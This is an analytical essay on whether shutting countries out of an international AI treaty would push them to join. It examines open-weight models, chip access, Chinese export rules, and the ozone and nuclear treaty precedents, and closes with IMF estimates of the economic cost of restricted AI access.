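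Some governments hope to recover their costs by selling computing to foreigners, especially where electricity is cheap. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models this trade across 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Small disadvantages in regulation, finance or trust can cancel the savings from cheap power. Lokshin concludes that the main constraint is credibility, which includes stable rules, reliable power contracts and good political relations with buyers. If most rich buyers were inside a treaty, a country outside it would have poor political relations with them. The finding is less discouraging for a government that wants chips for its own offices and does not need foreign customers.

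### The shortage of public money

Even 1% of the budget is a lot for a government that already borrows to pay its bills. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a November 2026 article by David Grigorian, argues that public debt across much of the developing world leaves governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy. It also warns that governments often measure the full cost of such policy badly. For instance, a loan guarantee for a data centre costs the treasury nothing until the operator fails to pay.

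Borrowing has become harder for poor countries, partly because of AI. Technology companies are issuing hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds to build data centres, so they compete with poor countries' governments for lenders' money. The Russian newspaper Vek (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said poor economies' borrowing costs were at a 25-year high.

Outside lenders could supply the money that some governments lack for building AI at home. *From Divide to Delivery*, a paper from the American think-tank CSIS, argues that many governments cannot quickly raise the capital and skills for sustained AI work, and that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund should treat AI infrastructure as a core part of their lending. However, the United States has the largest vote in both institutions, so a country that it wanted to shut out might not get a loan.

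The Center for Global Development recommends that poor countries adopt AI, with better government and conditions in which businesses can use it productively. The advice makes sense on cost, because a clerk using a hosted model needs no data centre. But it depends on someone continuing to supply the model. A country that might lose hosted access would have to rely partly on models it can keep.

### How far open models trail the frontier

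Somebody else has already paid to train an open-weight model. But a country that uses one gets an older product, and estimates of how much older vary with who measures it and how.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. On its overall index of ability, the best open models released since January 2026 had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months as of late May, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Two later estimates for particular skills were longer. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and in October they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

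Performance can improve a lot in several months. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If it rose steadily, it gained about 36 percentage points in seven months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that developers could not have seen. CAISI judged the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests why estimates vary so much. Developers can tune a model to public questions, and those questions can end up in its training data, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model performs on new work.

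| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index, average since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | about 8 | CAISI |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, launched in July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see on a screen. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the frontier overall, and most likely six.

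Mowshowitz also judged Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled", meaning its developer had trained it partly on the output of other models. If so, some of what open models can do depends on access to closed ones. If American companies blocked this practice more effectively, open models might fall further behind closed ones even without any restrictions on open models themselves.

A delay of four to ten months matters little for much of a poor country's everyday work, such as translating a clinic's leaflets, because older models can still do it. Computer security is the main exception, because attackers can use open models too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A country with only open models would be defending itself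 with tools that any criminal can download, while richer countries used better ones.

### The hardware they need, and who uses them

The hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on the model's size. Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026, has a version with 31 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, which costs a few thousand dollars. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s. Servers usually hold eight, so a buyer would need three servers, and their 24 chips would cost $750,000 at MIRI's price.

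Small models are also improving quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card could match the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, a district hospital with one computer containing such a card could run a model about as good as the frontier models of late 2025. The computer could serve only a few people at a time, though, and would need reliable electricity and someone able to maintain it.

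Download counts show that open models are popular, but not where they are used. Lazarus (2026) reports in *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* that Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models and that other developers have made over 300,000 variants of them. These are worldwide totals. A download in Singapore may serve customers in Kenya, and a single copy may serve a whole university or go unused.

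Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and that the company's share of AI use was 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American companies restrict or refuse service in those three countries, so many people there seem to switch to a substitute. But most of them probably use DeepSeek's free website and app, not their own copy of the weights, so they still depend on a foreign host, now a Chinese one.

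Users choose open models for their price as well as for political reasons. Emily Weinstein, a former American trade official, told a panel that China can often supply both the models and the equipment to run them free or at much lower cost, according to Axios. Another former official, Saif Khan, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open models as calls for sovereignty grew. A buyer becomes self-reliant only if it gets the weights, the machines and people who can run both.

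### Who could stop publishing

Nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded, but a handful of companies decide whether to release new ones, and they can change course quickly. Developers in Kazakhstan and Latin America built national and regional models on Meta's Llama weights, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through hosted access. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but did not release the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus. Companies have good commercial reasons to withhold weights once a model is strong enough to sell.

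The best open models are now Chinese, so Beijing's policy matters most. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nine days later, Xi Jinping publicly called for open source and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against giving that statement too much weight, because Xi's next point in the same speech was a call for security and control. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both openness and control, and Webster thought they had not yet decided how to balance them.

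In October the Chinese government proposed rules that would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict another 26, according to Global Times' state-media account, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems.

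China's draft export controls treat hosted access and weights differently. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, even if the models contained restricted technology. The controls would apply when a company put such a model on servers abroad. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simpler licence. The commerce ministry said it partly wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

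These rules would suit a country that only wants cheap AI, but they make self-reliance harder. They require a licence for a copy of a model that the country could keep, but not for the hosted service, which a Chinese company can end in minutes.

Chinese companies have not stopped releasing open models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad by 22 October. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was not stopping open releases but was making clear that it could. The ministry took public comments until 15 November. Even under light licensing, a Chinese official would have to approve each new strong model before a hospital in Malawi could have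 its own copy.

### What a cap on AI training would do to open models

An international treaty could also stop new open models from being released, even if no government meant to punish poor countries. MIRI's draft limits training to 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that several well-known open models used more than four times that amount: 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.9 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. If the United States and China joined such a treaty, their companies could not train successors to these models.

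The models that a country outside the treaty had downloaded would stop falling further behind closed models, because nobody would be training much stronger ones. But they might never catch up. Members could keep running the closed models they had when the treaty took effect, while developers of open models could no longer train anything to match them. The lag would stay at about four to ten months' worth of progress unless the closed developers published their weights.

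A country could still make small adaptations to an open model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion more words or word fragments takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, far below the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. But the country would need chips, which members would have to refuse to outsiders under the draft.

A treaty could instead judge each model by what it can do, as the government institutes in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would. Inspectors might then accept a model offered through a monitored service but object to the publication of its weights. This would be reasonable on safety grounds, but published models would always be weaker than hosted ones. If members reserved hosted access for themselves, countries outside the treaty would have only the weaker models.

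### Getting around a block

A country can also try to smuggle in chips that suppliers refuse to sell it. Chips reach banned buyers this way on a large scale, as the estimates for China show. A small, poor buyer is in a worse position than a Chinese technology company because it has less money to pay smugglers' markups, and the manufacturer will not repair faulty goods. A few dozen chips might be enough for a ministry and would be easy to hide, but a national data centre would be conspicuous.

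Restrictions on hosted access are easier to evade, because users can hide their location or buy from a reseller. But the reseller may be able to read every request and can close the business without notice. An individual may accept those risks, but a health ministry could hardly send patients' records through a reseller.

There is good evidence that blocking ChatGPT by country did little to stop scientists from using it in its early days. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific papers from countries where OpenAI did not offer it, including China and Russia. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers trained a program to recognise this style by comparing abstracts from before ChatGPT's release with versions that ChatGPT had polished, then ran it on papers from three large preprint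 servers.

By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT use, and use was 7.7% higher in the blocked countries than elsewhere. The difference appeared before Chinese researchers had wide access to a major legal alternative. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy also found more use in the blocked countries when they compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They made this comparison because scientists who do not work in English have more reason to want help with their writing, which might have explained the difference.

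The block clearly failed to keep scientists out. But scientists are unusually well educated and connected, and polishing an abstract takes only a few minutes of access. The study does not show whether a nurse or a small trader would manage the same, or whether an organisation could run a daily service this way. Suppliers have also had three years since then to improve their checks, and evading a block does not help when a supplier switches a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

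### What a shut-out country would still have

If suppliers cut Malawi off from hosted services and new chips, it could still have a competent general model. Its engineers could download one for free, train it further in Chichewa, run it without sending anyone's records abroad and keep using it for as long as the hardware lasted. The model would be good enough for translation, drafting, teaching materials and much ordinary programming. Having it would also strengthen Malawi's bargaining position, since a government with a tolerable substitute does not have to accept every condition a supplier sets.

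An open model would not give a country outside the treaty enough computing power to serve its whole population, or the newest models for defending its networks. The country would also have no supplier to call when something broke. It would fall further behind if companies stopped releasing open models. A model that was six months behind when releases ended would be 18 months behind a year later, and the gap in capability would widen faster if AI progress sped up.

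Even Malawi could afford a modest reserve. Three servers able to run Kimi K3, together with an adaptation project the size of Latam-GPT, would cost about $1.3 million, or 0.03% of a year's government spending, plus electricity and the engineers' salaries. The government would have to buy the servers and train the engineers before a ban, because chips would be hard to get afterwards, even though the weights would still be easy to get.

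## Whether exclusion makes countries join and comply

A government with a few servers and a good open model can delay signing a treaty without losing much. Supporters of exclusion expect it to sign eventually, because the disadvantages of staying out will grow each year. Governments have tried exclusion twice on a large scale. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. Nuclear suppliers restricted sales to India for more than three decades, but India built its own reactors and bombs and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

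### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. They also destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It first required developed countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. Members later tightened this requirement to a nearly complete phase-out by the end of 1995.

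The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the treaty's Article 4 restrictions on trade with non-parties came in stages. Members stopped importing the main CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stopped exporting to them in January 1993. They also banned imports of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members had threatened to ban goods made with CFCs even if the goods no longer contained any, which would have covered much of the electronics industry. They dropped that idea in 1993 because detecting the traces would have cost far more than it was worth.

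An accounting rule also gave exporters a reason to recruit their customers. The treaty limits each member's consumption, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFCs and exports 40, so its consumption counts as 60 tonnes. Under the original treaty, members could not subtract exports to non-members after 1992. If the buyer stayed out, the exporter's consumption would count as 100 tonnes, and it would have to make deeper cuts at home. Members later replaced this rule with the full export ban.

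A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban without joining. Paragraph 8 of UNEP's *Article 4* lets members trade with a non-party if they find that it complies fully and has supplied the data to show it. Taiwan could not become a party, but it cut its CFC use on the developed countries' timetable, partly to protect its exports. MIRI's draft AI treaty has no such general exemption, although its drafters suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan.

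### More time and money for poorer members

Article 5 gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. Their final deadline for the main CFCs was 2010. Before then they could increase their use, and many did. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and related fire-fighting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does, rose from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes in China and from 2,390 to 7,000 tonnes in India. Joining committed these countries to future cuts but required little of them at first.

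In June 1990 members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". These are the extra costs of complying, such as replacing a refrigerator factory's equipment with a CFC-free version. The Fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that approves projects. The Fund's largest budget so far is just under $1 billion, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations.

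### When countries joined, and why

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1988 | Mexico joins |
| January 1990 | Members stop importing CFCs from non-parties |
| June 1990 | Members agree to create the Multilateral Fund |
| January 1991 | Malawi joins |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | Members stop exporting CFCs to non-parties |

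South Korea is the best-documented case of a country that joined because of the trade ban. In 1990 it made 52% of the controlled chemicals it used, up from 36% a year earlier, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. Aid from the Fund does not explain the decision well, because early estimates put South Korea's costs far above what the Fund was likely to pay, and the country later agreed not to draw on it.

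Members gave up on restricting goods made with CFCs the year after South Korea joined, so they would not have carried out the threat to its electronics. Evidently, a threat can persuade a country to join before anyone knows whether carrying it out is practical.

India and China were harder to threaten because their home markets were large enough to support their own CFC industries. Both said they would join only with adequate financial help, and they joined after the Fund was set up. The OECD concludes that the money persuaded these two countries to join, and that the trade ban then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else because so few customers and suppliers remained outside. This is the tipping point that Barrett's model of trade sanctions predicts.

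The accession dates complicate that account. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) shows that at least 27 developing countries, including Egypt, Nigeria, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, had joined before the June 1990 meeting, although the OECD says that very few apart from Mexico had. Nobody had yet promised these countries money, though some of them may have expected it. They could also avoid a future trade ban by joining, at little immediate cost because they had ten extra years to comply.

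Not counting countries that inherited membership from a state that had broken up, only eight countries joined in 1991, then 21 in 1992 and 31 in 1993. The export ban took effect during this increase, which suggests that the threat mattered. But members also made the Fund permanent in December 1992, and the chemical industry was abandoning CFCs by then, so the dates alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

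In *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996), David Victor attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the trade sanctions and the Fund together. According to the trade researcher Duncan Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about what the ban was for. One aim was to get more countries to join, and another was to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the protocol. The OECD found very few examples of factories moving.

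Later statistical work supports the idea that trade pressure speeds up ratification. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, studied the treaty's amendments, which each country must ratify separately. Countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the amendments sooner, especially if those agreements contained clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. However, most of these countries had already accepted the original treaty, so the study is better evidence of how quickly members accept new duties than of why countries join.

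### How substitutes changed the bargain

Complying with the Montreal Protocol cost much less than industry had predicted. In 1987 American businesses sold about $28 billion a year of goods and services that involved CFCs, and manufacturers argued that no affordable alternatives existed. A year earlier, the chemical company DuPont had said it could supply substitutes in volume within about five years with the right incentives.

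Some replacements saved money. Texas Instruments redesigned its production to clean fewer circuit boards and cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year. Cheaper aerosol propellants saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, but the firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased theirs. These firms had a commercial reason to comply early, regardless of the treaty's requirements.

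The trade ban made staying out less attractive, while the Fund and the substitutes lowered the cost of joining. South Korea's case suggests that the ban could be enough for an exporter without much help from the Fund, but the Indian and Chinese cases suggest that it was not enough for a country with a huge home market. No country faced the ban without the grace period, and few faced it without the prospect of substitutes, so the treaty cannot show how exclusion alone would have worked.

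### How the ozone treaty treated members that broke the rules

Once a country had joined the treaty, other members used questions, help and occasional threats to get it to comply. A ten-member Implementation Committee reviews members that miss their targets or fail to report their data, and recommends how the full membership should respond. Victor reports that after the Committee invited delinquent governments to explain themselves, several quickly produced the missing figures. When Mauritania failed to report its data, members threatened to cut off its money from the Fund, and it responded almost immediately. These examples all involve reporting data, which is much easier than closing a factory.

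Russia was a much harder case. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they would miss the deadline for ending CFC use and asked for five more years. The Committee refused to change the rules for them and asked for plans to return to compliance. Russia was not classed as a developing country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. Another international fund, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), opened an ozone programme in 1995 for former communist countries in this position.

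Members attached conditions to the help. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* let Russia export controlled chemicals to certain other former Soviet states, provided nobody re-exported them. Russia would have to settle any questions about its reports or conduct with the Committee before receiving more aid. Russia objected to the export limits, and the other members adopted the decision anyway. Victor notes that, on one reading of the text, this was the first time the treaty's members had imposed substantial trade sanctions.

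Russia finished its phase-out almost five years after the treaty's deadline. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, according to the World Bank. The collapse of Soviet industry probably contributed. Ten donor countries then pledged $19 million to close the remaining plants, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Russia still missed its agreed targets for 1999 and 2000, but UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* records that it stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000. The World Bank paid $17.3 million to seven Russian companies after confirming the closures, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. If Russia had been expelled from the treaty, it could have kept selling CFCs to anyone willing to break the ban.

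Payment has drawbacks too. The OECD reports that some countries rapidly acquired CFC production capacity to claim more compensation for closing it. The different deadlines for rich and poor countries also let smugglers disguise illegal shipments as legal ones. Illegal trade totalled an estimated 20,000 tonnes in 1997.

Violations can also appear long after a country seems to have complied. In the 2010s, researchers using air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected new emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China without entering any factories there. The emissions fell after the discovery.

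### The nuclear treaty's promise of technology

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections. In return, Article IV promised them cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy, with particular regard for poorer regions. It set no quantities or prices and created no fund to cover the costs of compliance.

Article III of the treaty originally let members supply non-parties with nuclear material and equipment for peaceful use if inspectors could check those items. A non-party could therefore buy a power reactor that was open to inspection and still keep inspectors out of a reactor it had built itself.

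India exposed the weakness of this arrangement on 18 May 1974, when it tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. In response, seven governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, met in London in 1975 to coordinate their export rules. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed to make new supplies conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, but exempted the five recognised nuclear-armed states. India could not meet that condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

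Withholding supply did influence some countries. South Korea ratified the nuclear treaty in April 1975 after Canada and the United States made ratification a condition of helping with its new reactors. North Korea joined in 1985 because the Soviet Union promised it power reactors if it did, but the promise did not make it comply. The reactors never arrived, inspectors later found evidence of undeclared plutonium, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

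*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining. Judging exclusion by those three alone would be misleading, because successful threats are harder to observe. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American threats deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead and then faced sanctions mostly had little to lose from them.

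### What denial did to India

India had rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, a complaint its leaders later expressed with the phrase "nuclear apartheid", and it still refused to join after the cutoff. When Canada ended its cooperation, a power reactor it had designed was still under construction in Rajasthan. Indian engineers finished the reactor, which began commercial operation in 1981, more than seven years after the Canadian-built reactor of the same design.

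The fuel cutoff was less complete. The United States had built two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and agreed to supply their enriched uranium. After a 1978 American law required inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, France took over the supply, followed by China in the 1990s and later Russia. France and China were outside the nuclear treaty when the law passed. India lost its preferred supplier, but the reactors kept running because the other suppliers had different interests.

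India also developed its own industry. It made heavy water and fuel, adapted the Canadian design, and started its first largely home-built power reactor near Madras in 1983. Most later reactors could produce only about 220 megawatts each, while foreign companies were selling reactors more than four times as large. In the 1980s the government aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but reached only about 2,700. South Korea, which had joined the treaty and could buy from abroad, had about 13,000. South Korea was also richer and had put a larger share of its energy investment into nuclear power, so denial explains only part of the gap.

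The worst uranium shortage came three decades after the test. India's mines could not supply its growing number of reactors, whose average output fell from about 90% of capacity in 2002–03 to about 50% in 2008–09. The cutoff greatly slowed India's nuclear power programme but did not stop its weapons programme, which needed much less uranium. It also reduced outside knowledge of India's nuclear activities, because many of the reactors India built itself were closed to inspectors.

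### The 2008 waiver

The United States wanted India as a strategic partner and agreed in 2005 to seek an exception for it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted one on 6 September 2008, which let India buy fuel and reactors without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. In exchange, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and open 14 of 22 existing or planned power reactors to inspection. Six of the 14 used foreign technology and already came under inspection agreements, so the deal opened eight more to inspection.

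Imported uranium soon relieved the shortage. France agreed to supply 300 tonnes, and Russia and Kazakhstan about 2,000 tonnes each. Within about four years, average output was back to roughly 80% of capacity. Foreign reactors were harder to get. By the end of 2025, no American or French power reactor was under construction in India, partly because a 2010 law had exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

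The waiver can be read as evidence that exclusion works or that it fails. India needed fuel badly, so three decades of denial may have helped win inspections at eight more reactors. But India got the fuel on better terms than countries that had joined. Brazil had accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities and given up the right to a bomb, while India kept eight power reactors and its weapons sites closed to inspectors. Washington's wish for a partner against China, which had nothing to do with India's compliance, also helped bring about the waiver. Another large country could reasonably conclude that it should hold out until a major power needed its friendship.

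### The supercomputer India could not buy

In the 1980s India tried to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer. The US government feared that India might use it to design weapons, and in 1987 offered a less powerful model for weather forecasting. India bought that model, and in 1988 it created the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build supercomputers of its own. The centre had three years and about 300 million rupees, then roughly $20 million.

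The result was the PARAM 8000, which India unveiled in 1991. It had 64 processors that worked on different parts of a problem at once. The processors came from Inmos, a British chip company, so India replaced an American machine with an Indian design that used imported parts. The refusal helped start an Indian supercomputing programme that still exists.

India would find this much harder to repeat with AI. The United States refused to sell India the finished supercomputer, but India could still buy the parts. A few companies and countries now control both the best AI chips and the equipment to make them, and MIRI's draft would withhold both. Even China, with far more money and engineers than India had in 1988, has not caught up.

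### Which precedent AI resembles

Llerena (2023) notes in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* that nuclear experts have warned against copying nuclear institutions for AI. The comparison is still useful if made one feature at a time.

| Feature | Ozone treaty | Nuclear treaty | AI | Closer precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Several rich countries, but India and South Korea could make their own CFCs | Few reactor builders, more sellers of uranium | Very few for chips, more for open models | Nuclear for chips, ozone for open models |
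| Substitutes | Often cheap, and much less harmful to the ozone layer | Home-built reactors, often closed to inspectors | Open models months behind, and scarce Chinese chips | Nuclear |
| Detection | Air samples reveal large emissions | Large plants and tests are visible, small secret sites are not | Large data centres are visible, small clusters and copied weights are not | Nuclear |
| Value of the good | Useful but replaceable | Modest as electricity, very high as a weapon | High and rising, with military uses | Nuclear for rivals, ozone for small importers |
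| Payment for complying | A fund covered extra costs | A promise of technology, without a compensation fund | No binding payment in the main drafts | Nuclear |

Chip supply is even more concentrated than reactor supply was. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands all enforced the exclusion, a shut-out country could not easily find another source of the best hardware, the way India turned to France for fuel. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so the loss would build up much faster than India's uranium shortage did. These differences make the threat stronger than the Indian case suggests, but open models weaken it by giving outsiders a substitute.

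Substitutes are probably the most important difference from the ozone treaty. When a Chinese factory replaced CFCs with another chemical, it lost its reason to resist the treaty and did much less damage to the ozone layer. A country that replaces American AI chips with its own has less to gain from joining, but it can still train a dangerous model on hardware that members did not sell and cannot track. India's uninspected reactors had the same effect. AI exclusion would work more like the ozone ban if members could offer a safe system that did everything a shut-out government wanted. For many poor countries, a monitored hosted model might come close.

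Countries want AI for different reasons. A government that believes AI will decide future wars may accept huge losses to keep developing it, as India did for its nuclear bomb. A small country that wants AI for its exporters and hospitals is closer to South Korea in 1992, because it wants market access more than independence. The threat of exclusion should work better on such a country, although the country also poses much less danger.

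Paying countries to comply would cost more this time. The Multilateral Fund's first three-year budget was $240 million, including the money for India and China. The UN secretary-general's proposed AI fund would have more than twelve times as much, but that is still tiny compared with what AI companies spend on compute. The $17.3 million that helped close Russia's factories would buy only about 550 H100s. A fund could pay for a poor country's inspectors and some shared computing, but it could hardly compensate China for giving up frontier AI.

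The ozone treaty's leading members were giving up CFCs themselves, so they were asking other countries to accept a limit they had already accepted. That advantage would be hard to reproduce in an AI treaty while the United States keeps building the AI it withholds.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Government archives may hold better evidence on the ozone treaty. Cabinet papers from South Korea, Malaysia or Thailand could show whether ministers discussed the trade ban before their countries joined, and what they expected to lose. Researchers could also test whether the countries that exported the most to treaty members in goods that used CFCs joined first. If the threat made countries join, this pattern should appear even after allowing for income and the money they could expect from the Fund.

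The effects of the penalty and the aid could be easier to tell apart if an AI treaty's members introduced them at different times. Suppose they announced a chip ban in one year and offered to pay for inspectors two years later. If countries that depended heavily on imported chips joined in the first period and others waited for the money, both effects would be visible. Kazakhstan's continued membership of both coalitions is little evidence about whether exclusion works, because Washington has not refused it chips for staying in both.

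Inspectors would need to compare the chips manufacturers shipped to each country with those found in its declared data centres, because a country can sign a treaty and still break it, as North Korea did. They would also need to track what happened outside the treaty. If Huawei's output rose from less than 4% of Nvidia's to a quarter within a few years of a ban, members would be losing leverage over countries that could buy from China. If it stayed near 4% and countries with no frontier developer began to accept inspections in exchange for chips, the case for exclusion would be much stronger for those countries, though still not for China.

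## What a country without resources loses when it is shut out

Small countries that buy their technology abroad are the most likely to join a treaty to avoid exclusion. But some of them would spend years outside it because a parliament delayed ratification or a government could not pay for inspectors. How much they lose in those years determines whether exclusion is a mild penalty or a serious harm to people who pose no danger.

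No study has measured exclusion by an AI treaty, since no treaty has imposed it. Researchers have studied a short national ban on ChatGPT, and trials that gave AI tools to people in poor countries. Economists have also modeled how AI will affect rich and poor countries, and one model, which includes a scenario with restricted access, estimates the loss at about 1% of a poor country's output after ten years. The true figure could be close to zero for a country that can hardly use AI, or several times higher if AI improves quickly and the country is ready to use it.

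### The IMF's scenario with half the access

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), start with the productivity gain that AI would bring to a benchmark country. They scale it for each region of the world:

regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access.

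Exposure is the share of jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It is 0.77 for the United States and 0.35 for the low-income group. Access equals 1 if nothing prevents a region from getting AI technology. Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy in which countries trade, borrow and invest.

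They ran a high and a low version because economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity. American productivity rises by 4.3% over ten years in the high version and by 1.5% in the low version. Gross domestic product (GDP) grows more than productivity because firms also invest more. The table gives the high version.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, full access | With restricted access |
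|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | Almost unchanged |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | Almost unchanged |
| China | 3.5% | Almost unchanged |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | About 1 point lower |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia and some neighbours | 3.0% | About 1 point lower |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | About 1 point lower |

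The restricted scenario sets access to 0.5 for low-income countries and for every emerging economy except China. Cerutti and colleagues had export controls and geopolitical rivalry in mind, which would leave these countries short of advanced chips, data and infrastructure. The reduction of about 1 point is an average across the affected groups. Emerging economies lose more than low-income countries because more of their jobs suit AI and they are better prepared to use it. This implies that Brazil or Vietnam would lose a larger share of GDP than Cameroon.

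In Malawi, where the average income is roughly $600 a year, one point of GDP is only about $6 a person. Malawi is also in a residual group whose gains from AI are even smaller, at 2.2% with full access. The model's results reveal little about individual countries in that group, since Cerutti and colleagues used the low-income group's values for its exposure and preparedness.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that access falls from 1 to 0.5. Cerutti and colleagues chose 0.5 to illustrate a severe restriction, and did not estimate it from any real ban. If the loss is roughly proportional, cutting access to 0.9 would lower GDP by about 0.2 points instead of 1, and cutting it to zero would lower GDP by about 2. Under the low version of AI's productivity effect, halving access would lower GDP by only about a third of a point.

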